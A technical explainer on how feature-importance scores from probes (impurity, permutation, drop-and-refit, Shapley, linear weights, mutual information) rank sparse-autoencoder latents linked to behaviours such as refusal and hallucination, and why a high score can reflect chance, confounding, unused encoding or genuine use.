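# Validating feature-importance methods for probing learned representations in neural networks

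## Ranking a network's latents by their relation to a behaviour

Researchers use feature-importance ranking to find which of a neural network's internal variables are associated with a behaviour, such as refusing a request or giving a wrong answer. They run the network on many inputs, record its internal variables, and label each input by whether the network showed the behaviour. They then train a separate classifier to predict the label from the variables. Many classifiers, including random forests (large sets of decision trees that vote on each case), provide a score for how much each variable contributed. The researchers sort the variables by that score and treat the highest-ranked ones as candidates to read, monitor or alter.

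Data analysts have long used such scores on ordinary tables of measurements. People who apply them to a neural network usually want to show that the network uses the top-ranked variable, out of perhaps 100,000, to produce the behaviour. A top rank alone doesn't show this, because the classifier works only from a table of recorded numbers, and a variable can rank first for several quite different reasons.

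### From transcripts to a ranked list

Suppose a chat model sometimes refuses requests, and researchers want to know which of its internal variables are associated with refusal. They run the model on a few thousand prompts and save its replies, along with the activation vectors from one layer. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces an activation vector for every token, which is a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input.

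The entries of the vector could themselves serve as the variables to rank. They are hard to read, though, because networks seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have entries, so that each entry takes part in many concepts at once. Researchers therefore often pass the vector through a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second and much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

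h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a fixed direction learned by the SAE, and zⱼ is the amount of that direction present at this token. Training favours a close reconstruction and penalises non-zero values of z, so almost every zⱼ is zero for any given token. A *latent* is either an entry of the network's own vector or a unit of the dictionary; many papers call it a "feature". In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) study the speech-transcription model Whisper. For its small version, they expand each vector of 768 numbers into 6,144 latents, of which 50 are active at a time.

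A dictionary's latents need not match concepts one to one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, notes that one concept can split over several latents and that a specialised latent can activate in place of a broader one on some inputs. A latent that stays at zero is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

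Each transcript now has a row of latents for every token but only one mark for behaviour, so the researchers have to collapse the rows into one. Aparin and colleagues average each latent over the positions where it is non-zero, which discards how often it fired. With text, many researchers take the maximum instead. In a LessWrong post on SAEs as tools for data analysis, Nick and Lily explain that they care more about a property's strongest appearance in a text than its average presence. They add that another method would better distinguish short texts with one occurrence from long texts with many. The choice can considerably affect how well the latents predict behaviour. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Meta's language model Llama 2 7B had put unsupported statements into a summary. The area under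 the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.75 with latents from the last token only and 0.82 with the maximum over the whole response.

Taking the maximum makes a latent more likely to count as active in a longer text, because it has more chances to fire. Suppose a latent fires at random on 1% of tokens, regardless of what the model does next. It will be active somewhere in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of 50-token prompts and in 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78% of 150-token prompts. If the model refuses long prompts more often, this latent will predict refusal.

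The *behavioural label* records whether the model showed the behaviour on each example. It can come from people, a fixed rule or another model. Aparin and colleagues use a rule that counts a clip without speech as a hallucination when Whisper's internal filter classifies it as speech. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) labels single steps of a model's written reasoning as correct or incorrect, partly with a larger language model as judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 84% of about 700 steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26, though Zhao and colleagues point out that kappa can understate agreement when one label is rare. Labelling errors carry over into the ranking. Behavioural labels also differ from input labels, which describe the example regardless of what the network does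 with it. *AudioSAE* (2026) uses input labels when it ranks 6,144 latents by their relation to a speaker's accent or gender.

The data form a table with one row per example, one column per latent and a final column of labels. A *probe* is a separate classifier that predicts the label from the other columns. It may be a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the latents, or a tree ensemble, which repeatedly splits the examples at thresholds on single latents. Researchers test the probe on rows held out from fitting, then compute an *importance score* for each latent. For a logistic regression, this can be the size of the latent's weight. Tree ensembles offer several other scores, which can order the latents differently. The *ranking* lists the latents in order of score.

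The next step is to inspect the top-ranked latents. Xiong and colleagues collected 24 passages for each latent they wanted to describe, 12 with its highest activations and 12 spread across its activation range. They then had GPT-5 summarise what the passages had in common.

Some researchers score each latent alone, without a probe. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks latents by how much more often they fire on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026), which compares robot-control models, calculates, among other statistics, how much of the variation in a robot's next movements a single latent accounts for. These measures avoid the quirks of a particular classifier, but they rely on the same kind of table.

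None of this changes the model's computation. To change it, a researcher replaces a latent's value zⱼ with z′ⱼ while the model runs, which turns the activation h into h + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ. *Ablation* removes the latent's contribution by setting z′ⱼ to zero. *Steering* increases the contribution.

### Published uses

Tree ensembles trained directly on individual latents appear to be rare in print. The clearest case is the detector that Xiong and colleagues built for retrieval-augmented generation, a set-up in which a model answers from supplied documents. The label records whether the answer contradicts the documents or goes beyond them. Their main source, RAGTruth, holds nearly 18,000 responses from a range of models, and for Llama 2 7B they worked with the responses which that model had written. The SAE had 131,072 latents. Xiong and colleagues took each latent's maximum over the response, ranked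 the latents by mutual information with the label (a measure of how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another), and kept the top 1,000. The probe was an explainable boosting machine. It fits small decision trees one after another, each to a single latent, so that the trees for latent j add up to a curve fⱼ and the prediction is a plain sum:

log-odds of hallucination = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

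The AUC on held-out responses was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier detector in the comparison. A held-out test is the right kind of support for the main claim, which is about detection. Xiong and colleagues also make claims about single latents. For example, latent 22790 in Llama 3.1 8B fires around unsupported numbers and dates, and its curve rises with activation, but in their own interventions, raising the latent made the output more faithful to the source.

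Zhao and colleagues also chose boosted trees, but their columns are summary statistics of a graph of latents rather than individual latents. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they replaced one component of every layer with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates the component's output instead of reconstructing its input. For each reasoning step, they then graphed which latents influenced which on the way to the answer. The statistics given to the probe described how many latents were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. The data comprised 126,624 steps of Boolean logic (0.2% with errors), 155,434 of arithmetic (1.2%) and 8,737 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems (6.6%). On arithmetic, the probe's AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative.

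The importance scores here rank statistics, not latents, so the researchers had to find the relevant latent themselves. In one problem, the model had multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the addition inside the brackets. The scores pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer, and the researchers searched the graph and found a latent associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model did the addition first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the error signatures are causally implicated in the errors, but they describe the intervention as a proof of concept.

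Aparin and colleagues used a linear probe and went directly from the ranking to steering. They trained the probe on 61,896 clips without speech, took the latents with the largest weights of either sign, and moved each one in the direction that the probe associated with fewer hallucinations. This reduced Whisper small's hallucination rate on the test clips from 72.63% to 14.11%. They trained a probe first because they reasoned that a reliable linear boundary between clips that produce hallucinations and clips that don't implies a direction along which the model's behaviour can be steered. But a boundary exists whenever the recorded activations differ between the two groups, whether or not the difference affects later layers, so it doesn't guarantee that steering will work. The support for their claim comes from the steering result, which is evidence about the chosen latents as a group and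 shows little about whether any one of them is ranked correctly.

Other work uses trees less directly, to predict hallucination. *Latent Debate* (2025) applies a tree-based classifier and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, to summary measures of a model's layers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) trains a random forest and a logistic regression on a model's activations.

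### Four explanations of a high score

A latent may rank at the top of such a list because of *chance or a bias of the probe*. Among 131,072 latents with no relation to the label, about 131 will pass a significance test at the 0.001 level. Some scores also favour certain kinds of column, such as those with many distinct values. If chance or bias explains the rank, the ranking shows only that this probe, fitted to these rows, used this latent.

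The latent may instead follow a *confounder*, a property of the input or setting that is related to both the latent and the behaviour. Prompt length is an obvious candidate. *PHRBench* (2026) reports a predictor of how models reason after a hallucination, based on 24 properties of the prompt. Total length accounted for 20.75% of the importance and the next most important property for 8.78%, though the paper warns against a causal reading. Any latent that follows length will share some of its predictive power. Using an SAE does not prevent this kind of problem, since *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers of malicious prompts pick up accidental regularities of their datasets from SAE latents too.

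The choice of examples can also introduce confounding. The refusal study compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, to exclude odd cases such as successful jailbreaks. Harmfulness and refusal coincide exactly in these two groups, so a latent that responds to harmful content gets the same score as one that causes refusal, and the paper relies on later interventions to distinguish them. A confounded latent supports a claim about the dataset, and a probe built on it will work as long as new inputs have the same correlation.

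A third possibility is that the latent carries information about the behaviour that the model does not use. Latents *encode* information if a probe can predict it from them, while the model *uses* that information if changing it changes the output accordingly. Redundancy makes it easy to mistake encoding for use. *AudioSAE* found that 10 to 150 latents captured most of what a probe needed for a two-way distinction, but erasing the information completely required suppressing about 2,000. When so many latents carry overlapping information, one of them can predict the behaviour very well even if later layers rely on others.

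A latent can also correlate with a behaviour without causing it because it fires too late. Xiong and colleagues describe a latent in Llama 2 13B that typically fires only once the model is already writing the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. In the arithmetic task of Zhao and colleagues, the AUC was 0.92 when they built the graph at the last token of a finished step and 0.86 when they built it just before the step began, so some of the signal arrives with the error or after it. On the word problems, the two AUCs were about equal. This need not matter for monitoring, because a latent that encodes the behaviour supports the claim that one can detect it from the model's internal state, even if the model doesn't use that latent.

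Finally, the model may *use* the latent to produce the behaviour. Most readers take a ranking to mean this. It is a stronger claim than the others because it predicts the effect of ablating or steering the latent.

Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey: "A useful predictor need not identify a variable the source model uses." They grade evidence for prediction separately from evidence for a role in the model's mechanism. For prediction, a correlation on training data is weak evidence, and performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline is moderate. Stronger evidence adds checks for confounding and for leakage of the answer into the data. For a role in the mechanism, the weakest evidence is that latents fire together with the behaviour, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate. Stronger evidence adds controls for the error that the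 SAE introduces and tests of other pathways through the network. A more accurate probe or ten times as many transcripts therefore strengthens the evidence that a ranking predicts the behaviour, but the evidence that its latents play a role in the mechanism remains weak.

### A running example

An invented example distinguishes the four explanations. A model refuses in 500 of 1,000 transcripts. The researchers record four latents while the model processes the prompt, before it generates any of the reply, and pool each latent into a single value per transcript.

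| Latent | Active in refusals | Active in the rest | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | The model uses it to refuse |
| B | 80% | 20% | An exact copy of A that nothing downstream reads |
| C | 70% | 30% | Active when the prompt is long |
| D | no difference | no difference | Continuous noise, a new random number for each transcript |

A and B have identical columns in the table, so a probe cannot distinguish them, and no classifier, importance score or amount of data can show which one the model uses. Intervening on the model does show this, because ablating A lowers the number of refusals while ablating B has no effect.

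C helps predict refusal even when A is known, although the model does not refuse because of length. Long prompts are just more common among the refusals in this collection. Given the label, C is independent of A. It is active in 70% of refusals and 30% of the other transcripts, whether or not A is active. Both latents are therefore active in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of refusals and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the other transcripts. When both are active, the model refuses in 56 cases out of 62, or 90%. When only A is active, it refuses in 24 out of 38, or 63%. A good probe that aims at accuracy will therefore take C into account. Only a comparison among prompts of equal length would show that C has no remaining relation to refusal.

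D has no relation to the label, so a fair score would rank it last. A, B and C are each either on or off, so a decision tree can split the transcripts on each of them in only one way. But D takes 1,000 different values, so a tree can split on it in 999 places, and in a finite sample some of those splits will separate refusals from the rest slightly better than chance.

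## How classifiers turn a fit into importance scores

The algorithm that fits a decision tree starts with all the transcripts in one group, called a node. It tries every possible split on every latent, keeps the split that leaves the labels least mixed, and repeats the search in each of the two new nodes. For a latent with many values, it tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values. Statisticians call this procedure CART (classification and regression trees), and many tree-based methods build on it (Li and Melikechi, *Just add noise*, 2026).

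### Impurity importance

To compare splits, the algorithm needs a number for how mixed a node is. A common choice is the Gini impurity. If a share p of the transcripts in a node are refusals, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that two transcripts drawn at random from the node, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.50 when they are evenly divided. A split reduces impurity by

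Δ = G(node) − (n_left / n_node) × G(left) − (n_right / n_node) × G(right)

where G is the impurity and n is the number of transcripts.

In the running example, 500 of the 1,000 transcripts are refusals, so the impurity at the start is 0.50. Splitting on A produces two nodes of 500, one with 400 refusals and one with 100. Each has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. Splitting on C produces two nodes of 500 with 350 and 150 refusals. Each has an impurity of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, a reduction of only 0.08, so the tree splits on A first.

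The algorithm can then split both nodes on C. When A is active, C divides the 500 transcripts into a group of 310 with 280 refusals and a group of 190 with 120 refusals. The groups' impurities are 0.175 and 0.465, and their weighted average is (310 × 0.175 + 190 × 0.465) / 500 = 0.285. The node's impurity was 0.32 before the split, so splitting on C reduces it by 0.035. The transcripts with A inactive are a mirror image and give the same reduction.

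*Impurity importance* (MDI, for "mean decrease in impurity") adds up these reductions for each latent, weights each by the share of transcripts that reach the node, and averages over the trees:

MDI(j) = (1/T) × Σ (nₜ/n) × Δₜ

The sum covers every node t that splits on latent j, across all T trees. For this single tree, A scores 0.18 and C scores 0.035. Some software rescales the scores to add up to 1, which gives 0.84 and 0.16.

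The score depends on the order of the splits. If the tree had begun with C, it would have ended with the same four groups and predictions, but C would have scored 0.08 and A 0.135. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, compare what a score of zero means for different importance measures and find no single meaning for MDI. MDI can reflect a latent's relation to the label on its own, its relation given other latents, or details of how the software chooses splits. MDI also tends to favour latents with many distinct values.

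### Forests, boosting and their built-in scores

A single tree can change a lot when a few transcripts change, so most researchers combine many trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from its own random sample of the transcripts, drawn with replacement, and at each node the algorithm considers only a random subset of the latents. The forest averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. The randomness makes the trees err in different ways, so many errors cancel out. It also changes the importance scores. If half the trees had to split on C first because the random subset at the first node excluded A, the average scores would be about 0.157 for A and 0.057 for C.

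Gradient boosting fits small trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far:

Fₖ(x) = Fₖ₋₁(x) + η × Tₖ(x)

For refusals, F is the predicted log-odds. Tree Tₖ fits the difference between each label (1 or 0) and the current predicted probability, and η is a small step size such as 0.1. A latent's score therefore depends on the error remaining after the earlier trees.

Boosting libraries usually report "gain" in place of Gini reduction. Gain is the approximate fall in the training loss from a split, sometimes with a penalty for complexity. In XGBoost, one widely used library, it comes from

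gain ∝ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ)

Here G_L and G_R are the sums of the prediction errors in the left and right nodes, H_L and H_R are the sums of p(1 − p) over the same transcripts, and λ is the penalty. In the first tree, with λ = 0, the gains from splitting on A and on C have the same 180-to-80 ratio as the Gini reductions. The two measures diverge in later trees because gain measures the reduction in the loss that remains after the earlier trees.

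The libraries also differ in how they combine gains. In XGBoost, "gain" is the average over all splits on a latent and "total gain" is the sum, while in LightGBM "gain" is the sum. Both also offer a *split count*, the number of times the trees split on the latent. The tree above has one split on A and two on C, one in each half, so a split count would rank C first. Anyone who reports "XGBoost importance" therefore needs to state which score they mean.

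### Permutation and refitting

*Permutation importance* starts from a finished probe of any type. The researcher shuffles one latent's values across the transcripts, so that each transcript gets a value from a random other one, and measures how much worse the probe predicts:

PI(j) = loss with latent j shuffled − loss with the original values

Researchers usually do this on held-out transcripts and average over several shuffles. The probe itself stays fixed.

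In the running example, the tree gives refusal a probability of 90% when A and C are both active, 63% when only A is, 37% when only C is and 10% when neither is. With a cut-off at 50%, it predicts refusal exactly when A is active and is right for 80% of the transcripts. Shuffling A makes it active in a random half of the transcripts and lowers accuracy to 50%, so A scores 0.30. Shuffling C changes the probabilities but moves none of them across the cut-off, so accuracy stays the same and C scores 0.

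Permutation importance depends on both the probe and the data, and a positive score shows only that this probe relies on the latent. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a linear model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical variables unrelated to the target. The term nearly cancelled out on unshuffled data, but shuffling x₁ alone broke the match, so the errors grew and x₁ looked important. The paper also shows that a non-zero score proves a relation between a latent and the label if the latent is independent of the other latents once the label is known. A and C meet this condition by construction, but there is little reason to expect latents from a real network to meet it. *Conditional* permutation shuffles a latent only in ways that preserve its relation to the other latents.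 A non-zero score then shows that the latent adds information about the label that the other latents lack, but the researcher first has to model how the latents depend on one another.

*Drop-and-refit importance*, which statisticians call LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), removes the latent's column and trains a new probe:

LOCO(j) = loss of a probe refitted without latent j − loss of the full probe

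Without A, the best probe uses C and reaches an accuracy of 70%, so A scores 0.10. Without C, the best probe still reaches 80%, so C scores 0. A's score is lower than its 0.30 under permutation because a refitted probe can use C instead, whereas the original probe still uses the shuffled values of A.

When importance is measured by dropping a latent and refitting the probe, the score depends on the data and the type of probe rather than on one fitted probe. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which the label equals x₁² and the data also include a column x₂ = x₁². Dropping x₂ makes a linear probe much less accurate because it can't square x₁, while a sufficiently flexible probe loses no accuracy. The method requires one new fit per latent, or 131,072 fits for an SAE with 131,072 latents.

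### Shapley importance

Permutation and refitting both remove a latent while all the others remain. *Shapley importance* instead averages a latent's added value over all orders in which the latents could arrive:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here m is the number of latents, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out latent j, and v(S) is the value obtained with only the latents in S. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings of the latents in which exactly those in S come before j. The scores add up to the value with all latents minus the value with none.

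The meaning of the score depends on v. If v is the accuracy of a probe refitted on the latents in S, the running example has four values: 0.50 with no latents, 0.80 with A, 0.70 with C and 0.80 with both. A adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.10 when it follows C, an average of 0.20. C adds 0.20 when it comes first and nothing when it follows A, an average of 0.10. The two averages sum to 0.30, the full improvement from using both latents instead of none.

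With many latents, refitting a probe on every subset is infeasible. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) instead keeps one fitted probe and averages its predictions over plausible values of the missing latents. Each latent's score is its Shapley share of the reduction in loss over the whole labelled dataset. For the example tree, this gives the same four accuracies and the same shares. On real data, the result depends on how the missing values are filled in. Ideally they would be drawn from their distribution given the known latents, but *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes that exact sampling from this distribution is intractable and that most implementations permute the values instead. When they do, SAGE breaks the relations between latents, as ordinary permutation does.

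TreeSHAP applies the same formula to single predictions, and uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every subset. Here v(S) is the average prediction when the latents in S keep their values from the transcript and the others take values from a background sample (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*). For a transcript with A and C both active, the tree predicts a 0.90 probability of refusal, against an average of 0.50. With A alone fixed, the average prediction is 0.77, and with C alone it is 0.64. The rise of 0.40 (0.403 before rounding) therefore divides into 0.27 for A and 0.14 for C. If only A were active, C would get −0.14, because its absence lowers the predicted probability. To rank latents over a dataset, researchers usually average the absolute values.

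This calculation doesn't use the labels, so if a probe has memorised noise, TreeSHAP still divides its predictions among the latents just as precisely. The Shapley values can also be unstable. Zhu and colleagues study how they vary when a few transcripts with unknown labels join the final nodes, or leaves, of a tree. For example, a leaf with 3 refusals among 5 transcripts predicts 60%, but two more transcripts could change this to anywhere from 3/7 (43%) to 5/7 (71%). Every Shapley value that depends on the leaf would then change too.

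### Why three correct calculations disagree

C has an impurity importance of 0.035, a permutation importance of 0 and a Shapley share of 0.10. All three calculations are correct and rank A first, but they measure different things.

Impurity reflects any change in the mix of labels. When A is active, C splits a group with 80% refusals into groups with 90% and 63%, which makes the labels more predictable. Accuracy doesn't improve, because both groups still have a majority of refusals. C's permutation score would be higher with a finer measure such as log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. Shuffling C increases log loss by 0.16 bits, and shuffling A increases it by 0.52. Dropping each latent and refitting increases it by 0.08 bits for C and 0.24 for A, about half as much, because the refitted probe doesn't rely on misleading shuffled values.

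The Shapley share also uses accuracy, but its 0.10 for C comes entirely from the order in which C is added before A and raises accuracy from 50% to 70%. Raskutti and colleagues describe the same effect in a chain where x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃ and only x₃ affects the outcome directly. Adding x₁ to a probe that already has x₃ doesn't improve it, but x₁ still gets a positive Shapley share because it helps whenever x₂ and x₃ are absent. In their simulations, SAGE did worse than all the other methods on such chains because it marked upstream variables as important.

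Someone shortening a monitor's list of latents can drop C if only accuracy at a 50% cut-off matters, but should keep it if the monitor has to output well-calibrated probabilities.

### Weights and scores without a probe

A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of refusal as b + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ, and many researchers rank latents by the absolute weight |wⱼ|. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use such a ranking as one of three that they compare. The weight is the change in log-odds when the latent rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Its size depends on the unit, since a latent recorded on a scale ten times larger needs a weight ten times smaller, so the columns need a common scale before anyone compares weights. An L1-penalised probe minimises

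loss + λ × (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which shortens the list of ranked features. Once the probe is trained, its weights determine the ranking without further use of the data.

Antverg and Belinkov also propose a score that needs no probe. They average each neuron's values for each label, then rank the neurons by the absolute difference between the averages, summed over all pairs of labels. With two labels, this is the *difference of class means*. It is quick to compute, but it misses a latent that takes middling values in refusals and both high and low values elsewhere if the two averages are equal.

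*Mutual information* does not have this weakness:

I(zⱼ; y) = Σ p(zⱼ, y) × log₂ [ p(zⱼ, y) / (p(zⱼ) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of latent value and label. The result is zero only if the latent and the label are independent. For a continuous latent, the researcher must estimate these probabilities from limited data, for instance by sorting the values into bins, so the estimated result may be above zero by chance. Both scores evaluate each latent separately and depend only on the data.

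| Score | A | C | Question it answers | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.18 | 0.035 | How much did splits on the latent unmix the labels? | Fitted trees and training data |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | How often did the trees split on it? | Fitted trees |
| Permutation importance (accuracy) | 0.30 | 0 | How much does this probe's accuracy rely on it? | Fitted probe and labelled data |
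| Drop-and-refit importance (accuracy) | 0.10 | 0 | How much accuracy would a new probe lose without it? | Labelled data and type of probe |
| Shapley importance with refitting (accuracy) | 0.20 | 0.10 | How much accuracy does it add on average over all orders? | Labelled data and type of probe |
| SAGE (accuracy) | 0.20 | 0.10 | What is its share of this probe's accuracy? | Fitted probe and labelled data |
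| TreeSHAP (A and C both active) | 0.27 | 0.14 | How far did it move this prediction from the average? | Fitted trees and unlabelled background data |
| Logistic-regression weight | 2.77 | 1.69 | How do the log-odds change when it switches on and the rest stay fixed? | Fitted probe |
| Difference of class means | 0.60 | 0.40 | Does its average differ between the labels? | Labelled data |
| Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 0.12 bits | How much does it reveal about the label on its own? | Labelled data |

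### Latents that matter only in pairs

Scores for single latents miss information that lies only in a combination of latents. Suppose that latents E and F are each active in half the transcripts, independently of each other, and that the model refuses when exactly one of them is active (the exclusive-or function). Each latent is then active in half of the refusals and half of the other transcripts, so its difference of class means, its mutual information with the label and its Gini reduction at the first split are all zero, even though the two latents together determine the label.

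A logistic regression also fails here. Its best fit sets both weights to zero and predicts 50% for every transcript, and no straight boundary can correctly classify more than three of the four combinations. A tree can represent the rule by splitting on E, which removes no impurity, and then splitting each half on F, which removes all 0.50. The main advantages of a tree probe over a linear one are that it can combine latents in this way and use thresholds. Once the tree has found the rule, shuffling either latent lowers accuracy by 0.50, and each has a Shapley share of 0.25. Impurity importance assigns the whole 0.50 to F only because the tree split on it second. Averaged over a forest in which each latent comes first half the time, each latent's impurity importance would be 0.25.

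Finding the pair is much harder when the table has thousands of other columns. CART is greedy, so it picks the best split at each node without checking which later splits it would make useful. At the first node, E and F look no better than noise, and among thousands of irrelevant latents, some will reduce impurity slightly more by luck. After a split on one of those, E and F still look useless in both halves. If the choices are effectively random, a path of ten splits through 6,144 latents has about a 0.3% chance of including E or F.

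*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) turns this argument into a proof for independent on/off variables that are each active half the time. For exclusive-or and similar functions, a greedy tree or random forest needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An exhaustive search for the best tree would need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but would take far too long to run. Greedy trees do much better when each combination introduces at most one new variable. In the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, x₁ and x₂ have effects of their own, and once the tree has split on them, it can detect x₃.

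Exact cancellation requires a balance that sparse latents rarely have. If E and F were each active in only 10% of transcripts, the model would refuse 90% of the transcripts with E active and 10% of the rest, so E alone would score highly. Max pooling over long texts may restore some of the balance.

The method can also exclude such pairs from the start. In the hallucination detector of Xiong and colleagues, the mutual-information filter would probably remove a pure exclusive-or pair, and a sum of single-latent curves couldn't represent it anyway. Refitting can miss interactions too. Raskutti and colleagues simulated paired interactions among 18 variables and found that drop-and-refit importance missed them, because their boosted trees had not learned the interactions well enough for removing a variable to matter.

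### Why linear weights can mislead

A latent with no relation to the label can also get a large weight in a perfectly good linear probe. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels from a brain recording. The first contains a signal of interest s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance:

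x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The weights are therefore 1 and −1, equal in size, although x₂ contains none of the signal.

The same can happen with latents. Suppose a probe predicts refusal on a set of prompts where length is unrelated to refusal. One latent responds to both harmful content and prompt length, and another responds only to length. The probe uses the length latent to correct the first one, so both get large weights. Statisticians call a variable like the length latent a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example: a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease may still use age to adjust the reading.

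The suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative channel. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The first channel's correlation with the label is 0.83, the second's is 0.04, and the best linear combination, x₁ + 2x₂, reaches 0.92. This combination gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

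Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the model. A probe is a *backward* model, which computes the label from the measurements, so its weights describe how to extract the signal. A *forward* model describes how the signal appears in the measurements, and its coefficients, called a *pattern*, are non-zero only where the signal is present. For a linear probe with output f(x), one can convert weights into a pattern with a formula that *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) restates:

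aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

For the second channel above, this gives −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0, the correct value. With two labels, the difference of class means is a forward pattern, so it avoids this error even though it looks cruder than a trained probe.

An L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that sparse weight vectors can highlight suppressors too, since the best prediction may require them. Permutation importance also assigns them a positive score, as the 2023 analysis shows. In the two-channel example, shuffling x₂ replaces the clean output s with s + d − d′, where d′ is the disturbance from another recording. The probe depends on x₂, so the score correctly describes the probe.

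Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode the signal accurately, with a surgeon who has to decide where it is safe to cut. A monitor for refusals is like the interface and should keep its suppressors. Researchers choosing latents to ablate or steer are closer to the surgeon. For instance, some of the latents that Aparin and colleagues steered may have had large weights only because they cancelled noise.

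Patterns also have limits. They are zero for E and F in the exclusive-or case, and non-zero for any latent that correlates with the probe's output, including C, which only tracks prompt length.

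## Mathematical and simulated evidence of bias in the scores

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which latents should score high, so a surprising ranking may be a discovery or an error. Statisticians avoid this problem by generating data in which they decide which variables affect the outcome, then fitting the classifier and checking whether the scores identify those variables. In simple cases they can also prove what a score will be. This kind of evidence can show that a latent ranks high because of chance or a bias in the probe, but it can't distinguish a confounded latent from one that the network uses.

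### Unequal numbers of splits

A continuous variable such as latent D gives a tree many chances to find a split that looks useful by luck. At a node with n examples, there are n − 1 possible splits on a continuous variable, compared with one on a binary variable. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) compares this to running many significance tests and reporting only the best result.

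Strobl and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 120 simulated cases, a random yes/no outcome and five predictors. One predictor was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None had any relation to the outcome, so an unbiased score would have the same average for all five. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance was strongly biased towards the continuous predictor and those with many categories. They then made the two-category predictor informative by setting the probability of a yes to 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Its average impurity importance barely rose, and it still didn't stand out from the four irrelevant predictors.

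Permutation importance did better, averaging close to zero for irrelevant predictors, but it varied more from run to run for those with many categories because the trees used them more often and closer to the root. A standard forest gave the informative predictor the highest permutation score in 93% of runs. When the probabilities were 40% and 60% instead, this fell to 41%. Strobl and colleagues raised the two figures to 99% and 73% with a forest that picks variables by significance tests and draws each tree's sample without replacement. Drawing with replacement duplicates some cases and omits others, which exaggerates chance associations in the original data.

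Impurity importance also depends on how common a category is. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, simulated genetic variants whose rarer form had a frequency between 5% and 50%. None of the variants affected the outcome, but their scores rose with this frequency, probably because trees soon run out of places to split on a rare category. In a node with ten examples, a latent that is active in 5% of transcripts has a 60% chance of being inactive in all ten, which leaves the tree unable to split on it, while a latent that is active in half of transcripts almost always varies.

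### Where the leftover noise goes

Li and Melikechi proved theorems that formalize these observations. Suppose that the label is independent of every variable. As the number of examples, n, grows, the probability that a tree first splits on a continuous variable approaches 1. This happens because a categorical variable offers a fixed number of splits, so its largest impurity reduction, multiplied by n, stays bounded, while the same quantity for a continuous variable grows without limit. If the trees have limited depth and each node they split holds at least a fixed share of the data, the continuous variables end up with all of the importance.

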